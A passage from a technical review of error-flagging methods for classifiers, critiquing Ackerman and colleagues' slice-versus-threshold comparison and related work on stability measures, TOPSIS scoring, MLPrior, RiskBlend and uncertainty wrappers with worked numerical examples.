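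The weight also gives the most influence to budgets with the fewest usable splits, where the variance estimate is least reliable. This may be meant to penalise strategies that often fail to find a rule, but the paper doesn't explain the choice, and the penalty fails when it is most needed. Suppose that only budgets of 5% and 10% count, and that at 10% all ten splits have a rule, with coverage of 0.34 in five splits and 0.42 in the other five. The variance at 10% is then 0.0016. The table shows how V depends on the number of splits that have a rule at 5%.

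| Usable splits at 5% | Variance at 5% | V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0016 | 0.00051 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.00082 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00025 |
| 0 | none | 0.00051 |

A strategy that finds a rule for the small budget in only two splits correctly gets a worse score than one that always finds a rule. But if it finds a rule in just one split, the variance for that budget is zero, and the strategy appears twice as stable as the one that always finds a rule. If it finds none, the budget is left out of the calculation, so the failure does not worsen its score. This calculation divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of splits. With the other common definition of variance, which divides by one less, V would be undefined for a single split.

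The largest budget usually drops out too, because a rule seldom flags exactly 20% of the cases. It would be clearer to average the variances without weights and report separately how often each strategy produced a rule.

Another weakness of V is that it uses only build coverage. A strategy could list the IDs of misclassified build cases until the budget is full. With an error rate of 15% and a budget of 5%, it would catch about a third of the errors in every split, so V would be close to zero, but the list would be useless on new cases. Computing the same variance on the evaluation data would show whether the strategy reliably catches errors it hasn't seen.

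Ackerman and colleagues also train a new random forest for each split, so V partly reflects differences between the forests. This suits a team that retrains its model every month, but a team that keeps one classifier for years would get a better estimate by holding it fixed and drawing only new build samples.

### Why random flagging looks stable

Random flagging has no cut-offs to fit and no slices to choose, so it can't overfit. Its coverage in any large sample is close to the budget. At a budget of 10% on Adult, it catches about 110 of the 1,100 build errors, and the standard deviation of its coverage across samples is only about 0.8 percentage points. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that this stability is useless, because the method gives no information about where the errors are.

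Random flagging also appears more stable because it catches so few errors. For a fixed rule, the variance of error coverage m is about m · (1 − m) / M, which rises until m reaches one half. Even a rule that always flags the same slice would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points on Adult if it caught 40% of the errors. Its variance would be about three times that of random flagging at a 10% budget. V doesn't correct for this by dividing by the coverage, as G does. This puts useful strategies at a disadvantage when V is part of a combined score.

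Random flagging does well on G only when there are many errors. By a rough calculation for budgets of 1% to 20%, its G would be about 0.01 on Adult and 0.12 on Avila. The Avila figure is worse than that of the overfitted slice rule in the invented example. Random flagging cannot overfit, but its coverage is so low that sampling variation is large by comparison.

### Whether the rules themselves stay the same

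Different rules can have the same error coverage. Suppose a strategy flags people over 60 who work long hours when fitted on one sample, and people in a certain occupation when fitted on another. Each rule flags 100 of 1,000 evaluation cases and catches 20 of the 50 errors. The variance of the coverage is zero, although the two flagged sets may have no cases in common.

Jaccard similarity, which compares slices by the cases they share, can also compare two flagged sets. Here it is 0 if the sets share no cases and 0.33 if they share 50. Because two build samples contain mostly different people, both rules have to run on the same cases, preferably ones that neither was fitted on.

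Random flagging fails this test because two random draws of 10% share about 1% of all cases and together contain 19%, so their similarity is about 0.05. At a budget of 20%, it would be about 0.11. A strategy's overlap should be compared with the chance level for its budget, since any two rules will overlap more as their budgets grow.

Other measures, such as the Dice–Sorensen index, compare the descriptions. The index is twice the number of conditions or rules that two lists share, divided by the total length of both lists. Two lists of seven that share five entries have an index of 10/14, or 0.71. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to a program that extracts a short list of rules from a random forest. The program counts how often each possible rule appears among the forest's trees and keeps the most frequent ones, on the grounds that a rule found in many randomised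 trees is unlikely to depend on a few cases.

SIRUS produced seven rules, such as "sex is male", for predicting which of 887 Titanic passengers survived. Bénard and colleagues then refitted it on ten overlapping parts of the data, and pairs of the resulting lists shared five to six rules on average. If all the lists had seven rules, the index would be between 0.71 and 0.86. The test was mild, since each part contained 90% of the passengers and any two parts shared eight-ninths of their passengers. By comparison, Ackerman's random build samples share only about 15% of their cases.

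Slice rules probably score much lower on the Dice–Sorensen index. Bénard and colleagues cite an older observation that removing 2 or 3% of the training cases can give a decision tree quite a different structure, and FreaAI builds its slices from hundreds of such trees. Ackerman and colleagues report no measure of overlap, so their results do not show whether the strategies with stable coverage also produced similar rules.

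A low Dice–Sorensen index isn't always a problem, because different conditions can flag nearly the same people, as "age 33 to 64" and "age 34 to 64" do. SIRUS largely avoids such near-duplicates by allowing only a few cut-offs per feature, typically the values that divide the cases into ten equal groups. Bénard and colleagues consider this restriction essential for stable rules and found that it hardly affects accuracy. A slice search could easily adopt it. If two features carry the same information, rules with no condition in common can also flag identical cases, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 1 and a Dice–Sorensen index of 0.

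Which measure matters depends on the use. A team that only wants to catch errors can use either of two unrelated rules if both catch equally many, and it might do better by splitting its budget between them. A developer who reads the slices to find out why a model fails needs their descriptions to agree across samples, because otherwise a different sample would lead to a different diagnosis.

High overlap doesn't prove that a rule is good, either. A rule that flags everyone over 60 regardless of the data scores perfectly on both measures. Similarly, Bénard and colleagues note that a model that always predicts the average is simple and stable but usually useless. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020), which extends SIRUS to numerical predictions, therefore treats simplicity, stability and predictive accuracy as minimum requirements for an interpretable model.

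### Unequal costs and changing populations

All of these measures treat errors as equally harmful. If a lender wrongly approves one loan of 500 dollars and another of 50,000, a rule that catches only the first has the same error coverage as a rule that catches only the second. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves but differ in the cost of their errors. It also shows that AURC and a cost-based measure can rank two systems in opposite orders. If the costs are known, a team can adjust error coverage by dividing the cost of the errors in the flagged set by the cost of all errors.

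A change in the population is harder to account for, because build and evaluation data from a random split differ only by chance. For example, the credit-card data that Ackerman and colleagues used all come from customers of one Taiwanese bank in October 2005. A low G on such data shows that a rule would have worked on other customers of that bank in that month, but it is no evidence about the following year.

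A confidence method that does best on one population can be the wrong choice for another. In 2024, Traub and colleagues tested a network that classified images of tissue samples. On images from the population it was trained on, a method that learns its own confidence score had an AUGRC of 0.003, compared with 0.008 for the ordinary predicted probability (lower is better). On images from a different population, both did far worse and their order reversed, with the learned score at 0.124 and the predicted probability at 0.091. AUGRC combines accuracy with the ranking of errors, so some of the deterioration comes from the classifier itself.

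Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, test confidence scores on cases in order of arrival. They use Android apps, some of them malicious, from 30 successive months up to December 2024. Each month, the methods choose a fixed number of uncertain apps, between 50 and 400, for analysts to label, and the classifiers learn from the new labels. One measure is error coverage at a fixed budget, which is the share of the month's errors that are among the chosen apps. Other measures are the trends in AUROC and in the share of apps that a threshold rejects. Each trend is the median of the slopes between every pair of months, so a few unusual months have little effect on it.

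Herzog and colleagues aim to reject a fixed number of apps per month. They reset the threshold at the start of each month using the confidence scores from the previous six months, which requires no labels. This can keep the number of rejected apps near the target when confidence drifts, but it can't correct the ranking if the lowest-confidence apps are no longer the ones most likely to be misclassified. For example, the CADE method treats apps far from known groups as suspicious, but the errors were concentrated among the apps that looked most typical.

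On the main dataset, detection quality, measured by F1, declined over the 30 months for every method, at every budget and in every repeat of the experiment. The method with the best F1 never had the best excess AURC, which measures how well a method's confidence ranks errors. The decline in F1 was severe on this dataset, mild on another and absent on two more, so a test on one series of months can't establish how fast rules in general go out of date.

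These experiments covered confidence scores and related measures but not slice rules. A lender could test both kinds of rule in the same way by fitting each one on loans from one year, then plotting its error coverage and flagged share for every later month once the outcomes are known. The plot would clearly show a slice's coverage falling from 40% of errors in the first month to 15% in the twelfth. A random split mixes all twelve months into both the build and the evaluation data, so the same slice could show steady coverage between those figures and a G close to zero.

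## What happened when slices and thresholds were compared

In 2023, Ackerman and colleagues compared slices and confidence thresholds on four public datasets, using a random forest as the classifier for each. The forests predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult), whether a bank customer will default on a card payment, which copyist wrote a page of the Avila Bible, and whether a simulated electrical grid is stable. Each of the ten build samples contains 15% of the cases, and the last two columns of the table follow from that percentage.

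| | Cases | Labels | Error rate | Build cases | Build errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 2 | 0.15 | 7,300 | 1,100 |
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 2 | 0.19 | 4,500 | 860 |
| Avila | 21,867 | 12 | 0.03 | 3,300 | 98 |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 2 | 0.12 | 1,500 | 180 |

On each build sample, Ackerman and colleagues ran FreaAI and then fitted every strategy at a series of budgets up to 20%. Three of the six strategies combined FreaAI's slices, one by set cover, one in rank order and one in random order. The other three were a confidence threshold, worst-label filtering and random flagging. Worst-label filtering produced a rule only on Avila, so the comparison on the other datasets covered five strategies.

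### Results by measure

The paper reports its results in plots and text, without a table of values, so the direction of each difference is clearer than its size.

**Errors caught.** Set cover and rank order had the largest areas under the error-coverage curve on the build data for every dataset except Avila. On the evaluation data, their areas were closer to those of the other strategies. For Adult, where the paper shows the full curves, both strategies stayed above the rest on the build data, and the gap narrowed on the evaluation data. Ackerman and colleagues take the narrower gap as a sign of some overfitting.

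**Stability.** The slice strategies varied about as little between splits as the baselines did, or less. Random flagging was stable too, as expected.

The slice strategies generalised poorly, catching many more errors on the build data than on the evaluation data. This contradicts Ackerman and colleagues' expectation that slices would hold up better than thresholds on new data. The researchers concede that their rules may be "overly specific".

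They also look at the harmonic mean of error coverage and the error rate among flagged cases on Adult, and suggest that a team could stop adding cases where it peaks. For a perfect rule, the peak comes when 15% of cases are flagged, which is the classifier's error rate. For the slice strategies, it tended to come only beyond the 20% limit, so a team following this advice would have flagged the full 20%. This is unsurprising, because adding a slice raises the harmonic mean whenever the error rate among the newly flagged cases is more than half the current harmonic mean. If the harmonic mean on Adult is below about 0.30, even cases drawn at random would usually raise it.

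### One score from three measures

To name an overall winner, Ackerman and colleagues use TOPSIS (Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution), a general method for ranking options on several criteria. They give a weight of 0.6 to the area on build data and 0.2 each to generalisation and stability. They don't spell out the calculation, but TOPSIS usually works like this:

1. For each measure, divide every strategy's value by the square root of the sum of all the strategies' squared values, then multiply by the measure's weight.
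2. Combine the best value on each measure into an imaginary ideal strategy, and the worst values into an imaginary worst one.
3. Compute each strategy's straight-line distance to both. Its score is the distance to the worst divided by the sum of the two distances, so it runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

By this score, the three slice strategies did best on Adult, credit-card default and the electrical grid. On Avila, the confidence threshold and the random order of slices did best. Ackerman and colleagues call set cover the most successful strategy overall.

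In an invented case, slices and a threshold are the only two strategies, and they are equally stable. On the build data, slices have an area of 0.35 and the threshold 0.25. Their generalisation scores, where lower is better, are 0.10 and 0.05. After step 1, they are 0.140 apart on area and 0.089 apart on generalisation. Slices have the better area and the worse generalisation, so they are 0.140 from the imaginary worst strategy and 0.089 from the ideal one. The slices' score is 0.140 / (0.140 + 0.089), or 0.61, and the threshold's is 0.39.

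If the areas were instead taken from evaluation data, and were 0.27 and 0.25, the distance on area would shrink to 0.033, and the scores would become 0.27 for slices and 0.73 for the threshold. This would change the winner even though the rules stayed the same.

Slices still catch more of the new errors than the threshold does, with an average evaluation area of 0.27 against 0.25. Their generalisation score is worse because it includes a penalty for the fall from 0.35, so the second pair of scores does not show that the threshold is better. To match the threshold's generalisation score, slices would need an evaluation area of about 0.31, almost a quarter more than the threshold's.

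The result also depends on the weights. With the build areas, slices beat thresholds only if area counts at least 1.9 times as much as generalisation. Ackerman and colleagues give area three times the weight but don't explain why. With equal weights, slices would score 0.34.

A TOPSIS score also depends on which other strategies are in the comparison. In the comparison that uses evaluation areas, adding the useless list of misclassified build cases' IDs as a third strategy reverses the order of slices and the threshold. The list has an area of 0 and a generalisation score of 1, and is assumed to be as stable as the other two. Its poor generalisation makes the difference between 0.10 and 0.05 tiny by comparison, so slices now score 0.98 and the threshold 0.93.

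The example suggests that a strategy's scores aren't comparable across datasets, though Ackerman and colleagues argue that the common scale from 0 to 1 makes them so. A score of 0.7 may reflect a good strategy or weak competing strategies. Avila is especially hard to compare with the other datasets because only its comparison included worst-label filtering.

### The head start on build data

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, slice strategies "outperform several common baselines", including a confidence threshold. Most of the support for this comes from build data, where the comparison favors slices. Set cover picks slices by counting the same build errors that the search used to find them, while the threshold doesn't use those errors. As a result, the slice rule's build coverage overestimates its coverage on new cases, while the threshold's is a fair estimate.

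A rough calculation shows how large this head start can be when errors fall completely at random. If the Adult build data were split into 100 equal groups by any criterion, the ten groups with the most errors would hold 10% of the cases but about 15% of the build errors, purely by chance. On new cases, the same groups would hold 10% of the errors. On Avila, where the average group contains only one error, the ten groups with the most errors would hold about 30% of the build errors and again 10% of the new ones.

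FreaAI's real head start could be larger than calculated, because it examines hundreds or thousands of overlapping groups, or smaller, because it drops groups that fail a significance test. Some of the slices may still be real, since Adult has more than enough errors to support real ones and part of the lead there survived on the evaluation data. But because of the head start, only the evaluation results can settle whether slices beat thresholds. The paper gives less detail about those results, beyond noting that the strategies became more alike.

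It also calls slice strategies "significantly better" than the baselines without reporting a significance test. In the electrical grid data, an evaluation sample contains about 180 errors. If a fixed rule catches 40% of errors in the long run, its coverage will vary between such samples with a standard deviation of almost 4 percentage points. Averaging ten splits reduces this variation, but by less than averaging ten separate samples would, because every split reuses the same 10,000 cases. A sound test would take the difference between the two rules' evaluation coverage in each split and account for the overlap between splits when judging whether the average difference could be zero.

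### Readability, model access and Avila

Ackerman and colleagues would prefer slices even if slices didn't clearly catch more errors. They argue that a threshold can select doubtful cases, but a developer who knows that 10% of cases fall below some confidence value still doesn't know what those cases have in common. If most of the flagged cases are people over 60, the developer knows which group to examine. The argument is fair for single slices, but the joined rules may be long, and none of the three measures gives shorter rules a better score.

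The other argument for slices, that they work without access to the model, matters little to a team with its own random forest, because common software returns the forest's probabilities along with its labels. Confidence was available for all four datasets in the experiment, so this advantage was not tested.

On Avila, the slice strategies that ranked slices by their errors lost their lead even on the build data. Ackerman and colleagues offer two reasons. Avila's features come from a long process of feature engineering, so models recognise the patterns easily and are more confident. The classifier also makes too few errors for the slices to generalise.

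The second reason is convincing. The original FreaAI study seems to have set the minimum slice size at 5% of the number of errors. If this search used the same minimum, a slice on Avila could have as few as five cases, and two errors among them would be enough to pass the significance test at 0.01. A search through many candidate groups will find plenty of such slices by chance. The random order of slices scored better than set cover on Avila, which fits this explanation because set cover relies more heavily on the build errors.

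The budget may also matter. A 20% budget on Avila allows almost seven reviews per error, compared with about one on the credit-card data. With that many reviews, a threshold can also flag cases of moderate confidence, which leaves fewer errors for a slice to add.

Ackerman and colleagues call Avila anomalous, but most teams hope for an error rate as low as its 3%. If thresholds do better whenever the classifier is accurate, the Avila result would matter more than the other three. One dataset isn't enough to establish that, and Avila also differs from the others in having 12 labels. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of labels from that of the error rate.

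### What the experiment left out

All the results come from random forests, which already benefit from averaging. A single decision tree may rank cases by confidence much worse, so slices could help more there. With boosted trees and neural networks, slices might be either more or less useful than with random forests.

Ackerman and colleagues used the forests' confidence scores without recalibrating them, though ordinary recalibration would probably have changed little. A fairer comparison would have used a model trained on the same build errors as the slices, like the second model in Rabanser and Papernot's test. That comparison would show whether the slices did better because of their form or only because of the extra labels.

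Ackerman and colleagues say they did not test what a team should do with a flagged set, and nobody in the experiment used one. The results therefore don't show whether slices or thresholds would help reviewers correct more errors or help developers improve the model more.

Four datasets are also a small sample. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 abstention methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. It also examined which classes the rejected cases belonged to and how the methods behaved on data unlike the training set. Checking which cases the 2023 strategies reject would similarly show whether a slice rule sends, for example, mostly older applicants to review.

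### An earlier test of geometric complexity

Some of the same researchers had already tried to improve on confidence. Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Data Quality*, score each case by how hard it should be to classify, before anyone trains a classifier. A case is hard if it lies far from the centre of its own class and close to the centre of another. Their score is

h = −ln( exp(−d_own) / Σ exp(−d_c) ), summed over all classes c,

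where d_c is the distance from the case to class c and d_own is the distance to its true class. With two classes, a case at a distance of 3 from its own class and 1 from the other has an h of 2.13. If the distances are the other way round, h is 0.13. One version of the score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely each class spreads in each direction.

Kour and colleagues first drew 1,000 artificial points from two overlapping groups of equal size and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between classes. The classifier made 63 errors. FreaAI, which searched for ranges with many errors, found a range of h that contained 65 points, almost all of them errors. The confidence range it found contained about as many errors among 309 points.

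The large advantage of h over confidence is misleading because h uses the true label. With two classes, h exceeds 0.69 exactly when a point is closer to the other class than to its own. A high h therefore means roughly that a simple classifier would get the point wrong, though the range that FreaAI found began lower, at 0.46. Anyone who can compute h for a new case already knows its label and can check the prediction directly. Using the predicted label instead would remove the problem, but h would then be another confidence score, the one a nearest-centre classifier gives to that label.

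The artificial data also allow a more relevant comparison, which Kour and colleagues don't discuss. FreaAI also searched the points' two coordinates, which produced ordinary slices. The table pairs each low-confidence range with the coordinate slice closest to it in size.

| Artificial data | Low confidence: points | Error rate | Slice: points | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal round groups | 309 | 0.20 | 330 | 0.19 |
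| One round, one elliptical | 151 | 0.50 | 137 | 0.39 |
| Three groups, one overlap | 426 | 0.34 | 185 | 0.27 |
| Three groups, two overlaps | 310 | 0.33 | 279 | 0.24 |

Low-confidence points have a higher error rate than the slice in all four rows, and the difference is clear in three. Some smaller slices had higher error rates, such as a 19-point slice with a rate of 0.74, but a lower confidence cut-off might have had the same effect. The data also suit confidence thresholds, because the points come from smooth, overlapping clouds, where most errors lie near the boundary between classes and a sensible model has low confidence. Slices can help when a model is confident but wrong about a group of points, and these data contain no such group.

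Kour and colleagues then used four sets of real text, calculating h for test cases from a numerical representation of each sentence. On ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel, the classifier made 22 errors on 800 questions. A low-confidence range of 26 questions contained practically all of these errors, while the best range of h contained about 15 among 124 questions. On HWU64, a set of requests to a personal assistant, the classifier made 814 errors. A low-confidence range of 1,133 requests contained about 780 of them, while the best range of h contained about 690 among 1,680 requests.

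The results on news headlines were mixed. The best range of h had an error rate of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the low-confidence range, but the low-confidence range was more than three times as large and contained three times as many errors. Kour and colleagues conclude that complexity is similar to or better than confidence. That overstates how well h flags errors, since it did worse than confidence on two of the datasets even though it uses the true labels. Complexity is mainly useful before training, when there are no confidence scores yet and a high h can point to mislabelled examples or overlapping classes.

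### Later tests on tables

The 2023 experiment did not include a second model that learns from the classifier's errors. *Test Input Prioritization for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes one in a method called MLPrior. MLPrior doesn't search for slices, but like a slice search it uses feature values to find likely errors. It also makes 100 slightly altered copies of the classifier and 20 altered copies of each case, and records how often the prediction changes. The second model, a ranking model built with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, then uses the feature values and these records to estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong.

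Dang and colleagues tested MLPrior on five tabular datasets, including Adult, with five types of classifier. They measured the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is the area under the complete error-coverage curve. A random order scores 0.5. MLPrior did better than all four confidence measures in all 25 combinations of dataset and classifier. Its average APFD was 0.833, compared with 0.726 for the best confidence measure.

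MLPrior's lead depended on the classifier. It averaged 0.05 over the best confidence measure in each combination when the classifier was itself an XGBoost model, and between 0.11 and 0.15 for decision trees, nearest neighbours, logistic regression and naive Bayes. On Adult with XGBoost, MLPrior scored 0.813 and the best confidence measure scored 0.793. XGBoost is usually the most accurate of the five on tables, so much of MLPrior's success may come from a strong model finding the mistakes of a weaker one. A team with a weaker classifier could replace it or, if there are only two labels, reverse every prediction that is more likely wrong than right according to the ranking model.

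The results still show that feature values can reveal errors that confidence misses, at least for simple classifiers. They don't show that a short list of slices would capture the same information, because MLPrior scores each case individually and doesn't produce readable rules. APFD is computed over the whole ranking, most of which lies beyond a 10% or 20% budget.

MLPrior did less well when Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, ran their own version of it on Adult, credit-card default and two other tables, with the same five types of classifier. On the credit-card data, it did worse than DeepGini in 18 of 20 comparisons. DeepGini is a confidence measure that gives the same order as ordinary confidence when there are two labels. On Adult, MLPrior did better than DeepGini for logistic regression and worse for decision trees.

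Srinivasan and Raphael, however, updated each classifier, for example by adding features or training cases, and counted only the cases that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. MLPrior learns to predict errors of every kind, so it may have done poorly partly because it wasn't built to predict only new errors.

RiskBlend, their own method, had the highest APFD in all 80 combinations of dataset, classifier and update. It combines four signals, including a case's distance from known new errors and the change in the model's probabilities between versions. Access to both versions gave it a decisive advantage over DeepGini, which uses only the new one. With two labels, an update can turn a correct prediction into an error only by changing the predicted label, and RiskBlend can detect those changes by comparing the versions.

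Srinivasan and Raphael's tests that removed one signal at a time are more informative. Removing the distance to known errors, the signal most like a slice, lowered APFD by 0.002 to 0.023, depending on the dataset. Removing the signal for movement across the decision boundary, which comes from the model's probabilities, lowered it by 0.033 to 0.075. In this setting, the model's own output helped more than the location of past errors. The averages need some caution because the paper gives RiskBlend's mean lead over DeepGini on Adult as 0.132 in one place and 0.077 in another.

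Confidence has worked about as well on images and text as on tabular data. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares methods for ranking likely errors on four image and two text datasets, each with ordinary, corrupted and deliberately manipulated inputs. Average ranks, where 1 is best, ranged from 5.8 to 8.3 for measures based on the model's uncertainty and from 5.8 to 10.7 for earlier methods designed for the task. Three of the specialised methods each came first in one of the 18 combinations of dataset and input type, but none was consistently better than the uncertainty measures.

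## Methods that use slices and confidence together

A team that has the model's probabilities can use slices and a threshold together. The simplest way is to add confidence to the table as a feature before the slice search. The search can then return a slice such as "age 33 to 64, 41 or more hours a week and confidence below 0.85", which leaves out people in that group for whom the model's confidence is higher. FreaAI can do this without changes. Kour and colleagues already used it to search for ranges of confidence, though not combined with other features.

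A slice like this is still readable, but it no longer works with a model that outputs only labels. Confidence is also often the best single predictor of errors, so many of the worst slices may be low-confidence ranges with a second condition that adds little. A rule built from these slices would flag nearly the same cases as a confidence threshold.

Slices can also summarise where confidence is low. A team fits a decision tree that predicts the model's confidence from the features, then uses the leaves with the lowest average confidence as slices. This requires no true labels, so the team can do it before any outcomes arrive. If the team still uses a threshold to flag cases, it catches the same errors as before, but a developer can now use the slices to see what the flagged cases have in common, which addresses Ackerman and colleagues' main complaint about thresholds.

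The team could instead flag whole leaves. It would then need only a new case's features to decide whether to flag it, but it would flag confident predictions inside those leaves and miss doubtful ones elsewhere. Either way, the tree can't reveal a group about which the model is confidently wrong, because the model's average confidence in that group is high.

### A separate threshold in each slice

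The third option uses a different confidence threshold inside a slice than outside it. In this invented example, a classifier makes 60 errors on 1,000 build cases, reviewers can check 100 cases, and a search has found a slice of 200 cases with 30 errors.

| Confidence | Slice: cases | Slice: errors | Other cases | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 20 | 9 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 20 | 7 | 30 | 4 |
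| 0.80 to 0.90 | 30 | 9 | 100 | 8 |
| Above 0.90 | 130 | 5 | 640 | 6 |

The slice is too large to flag as a whole. A single threshold of 0.80 flags 100 cases and catches 32 errors. A threshold of 0.90 in the slice and 0.70 elsewhere also flags 100 cases but catches 37 errors, because it replaces 30 cases from outside the slice that have an error rate of 0.13 with 30 from inside it that have a rate of 0.30.

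The thresholds are best when no such swap would help, which is when each group has about the same error rate near its threshold. If cases with the same confidence had the same error rate inside and outside the slice, the two thresholds would be equal. So using the slice helps only if its error rate differs from that of other cases *at the same confidence*.

Two thresholds are easier to explain than a list of 13 slices. But unlike a single threshold, they require true labels, and each one depends on only some of the errors. The two rules in the example both flag the same 70 cases, and each flags 30 more that the other does not. One set of 30 contains 9 errors and the other contains 4. If both sets had the same underlying error rate, a difference at least that large would occur about 21% of the time. With four times as many cases and the same observed error rates, it would occur less than 1%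 of the time. These percentages are too low if the team chose the thresholds after looking at the same errors.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper calculates an error probability for each prediction from the slice that the case falls in, instead of using the model's own confidence. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed the method, mainly for cars. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how it works.

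1. The developers list quality factors, which are readable conditions that could affect the model, such as rain, a dirty camera lens or the distance to a pedestrian. Sensors or separate models measure them.
2. A decision tree learns from labelled cases to predict whether the model's output is correct, using only these factors. Each leaf is a slice.
3. On a second labelled dataset, the wrapper counts the errors in each leaf and calculates an upper bound on the leaf's error probability. This dataset has to represent the conditions in which people will use the model.
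4. Another component estimates the chance that the model is operating outside its intended conditions, for example from a car's GPS position. The wrapper combines this with the leaf's bound.

The wrapper needs only the model's output, so it works with a model that gives no probabilities. It can also always give a short explanation of its estimate for a case, because each case belongs to exactly one leaf. A team with a review budget could flag leaves in order, starting with the highest estimate, and stop when the next leaf would exceed the budget. The leaves don't overlap, so the team would avoid the difficulties of combining slices that share cases.

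### The bound for one leaf

Suppose that 200 cases in the second dataset fall in a leaf, and the model is wrong about 4 of them. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could well be higher. A standard upper bound for n cases with k errors is the error probability u that solves

Σ C(n, x) · uˣ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ˣ = 1 − L, summed over x = 0, 1, …, k.

L is the statistical confidence level, which the developers choose and which is separate from the model's confidence in a prediction. With L = 0.99, the bound for this leaf is 5.7%. If the true error probability were 5.7%, the chance of seeing 4 errors or fewer would be 1%.

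| Cases | Errors | Observed rate | Bound, L = 0.99 | Bound, L = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 12.6% | 21% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 2.9% | 3.4% |

The calculation is valid because the tree was grown on separate data. FreaAI's significance test lacks this safeguard. Each bound still has a small chance of being too low, and with 30 leaves at the 99% level, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 26%.

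An upper bound on a leaf's error rate suits decisions about whether a system may act on a prediction, because it treats a leaf with little data as risky. It is less suitable for choosing which cases to review when reviewers' time is limited. A leaf with 200 errors in 4,000 cases has an observed error rate of 5% and a bound of 5.9%, while a leaf with one error in 50 has an observed rate of 2% and a bound of 12.6%. A team that ranks leaves by their bounds would review the second leaf first, although the best guess is that it has the lower error rate. To catch as many errors as possible, the team should rank leaves by their estimated error rates and use the bound only as a warning.

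### Comparisons with ensembles and softer trees

Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles in 2021. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, so it shows a model's own confidence at close to its best. According to Gerber and colleagues, the 2021 benchmark tested both methods under less than ideal conditions, such as limited training data, and wrappers were especially useful there.

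This is the most relevant evidence for wrappers, but it comes from the team that developed them. It also can't show by itself that dividing cases into leaves is what helps, because a wrapper can use information that the network never receives, such as a rain sensor reading or a GPS position. A second model with the same information might do as well or better without leaves.

A tree's error estimate can change abruptly at a split. If a tree splits at a distance of 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres might get a much lower estimate than one at 15.1 metres. In the 2022 study, Gerber and colleagues tried five alternatives to address this. One was a random forest, whose trees have different cut-offs. Another was a fuzzy tree, which sends a case down two branches with different weights and takes the weighted average of the leaves it reaches. The third was a soft tree, which does the same with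 a smooth curve at each split. The other two were ensembles of fuzzy trees and of soft trees.

The test used YOLOv3, an object detector, on images from a driving simulator, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. A detection counted as correct if its box had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.25 with the true box. The trees were trained on 1.2 million cases, and the bounds and the final test used about 400,000 each. The confidence level was 99.99%.

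Gerber and colleagues measured each method by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated error probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. A lower score is better, and giving every case the overall error rate would produce a score of 0.203. The score combines unspecificity, which is high if errors and correct outputs receive the same estimates, and unreliability, which is high if the estimates don't match the observed error rates.

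| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0.134 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.162 |
| Soft tree ensemble | 0.163 | 0.000 | 0.163 |

The random forest's score is only 2% better than the single tree's, and the other four scores are worse. Gerber and colleagues conclude that softening makes the estimates more specific but less reliable.

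The separate figures for unreliability and unspecificity are probably misleading here. Calculating them normally means grouping cases with the same estimate and finding each group's error rate. A tree has few leaves, so its groups are large. A soft tree gives almost every case its own estimate, and a group of one case always has an error rate of 0 or 1. Unspecificity is then zero and the whole score counts as unreliability, however good the estimates are. The soft trees' figures fit this pattern exactly. Taken literally, they would mean that the worst method separates errors from correct outputs almost perfectly. The overall scores don't have this problem and give little reason to replace the tree.

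The softer methods are also harder to explain. With eight levels of splits, a fuzzy tree can require a reader to follow 256 paths for one case. But softening can also help a team with a review budget. An ordinary tree gives all cases in a leaf the same estimate, so it can't rank them when the remaining budget covers only part of the leaf. Softening can break these ties.

One factor in the test, the distance to each pedestrian, would be hard to obtain on the road. The simulator recorded it, but a car can't measure the distance to someone it fails to detect unless another sensor picks that person up. Gerber and colleagues also did not compare the wrappers with the detector's own confidence.

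### Blood cells and dependent cases

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies wrappers to flow cytometry, which identifies blood cells by shining lasers on them one at a time. The cells carry fluorescent antibodies, and the brightness of each colour shows how much of a given marker the cell has. Small neural networks predicted whether each measured event was a lymphocyte, a type of white blood cell, and whether it was one of three subtypes. The data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 events each. Data from 33 donors were used to build the trees, another 33 to calculate the bounds, and the remaining 34 for testing.

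The wrapper for natural killer cells, one of the subtypes, had a Brier score of 0.00511 when it used only marker brightness. Adding the network's predicted label lowered this to 0.00486. The best version scored 0.00429 using separate trees for cells the network accepted and cells it rejected, plus two factors that compare a cell with others in the same blood sample. Adding factors that rank each cell's brightness within its sample worsened the score to 0.00588 or more.

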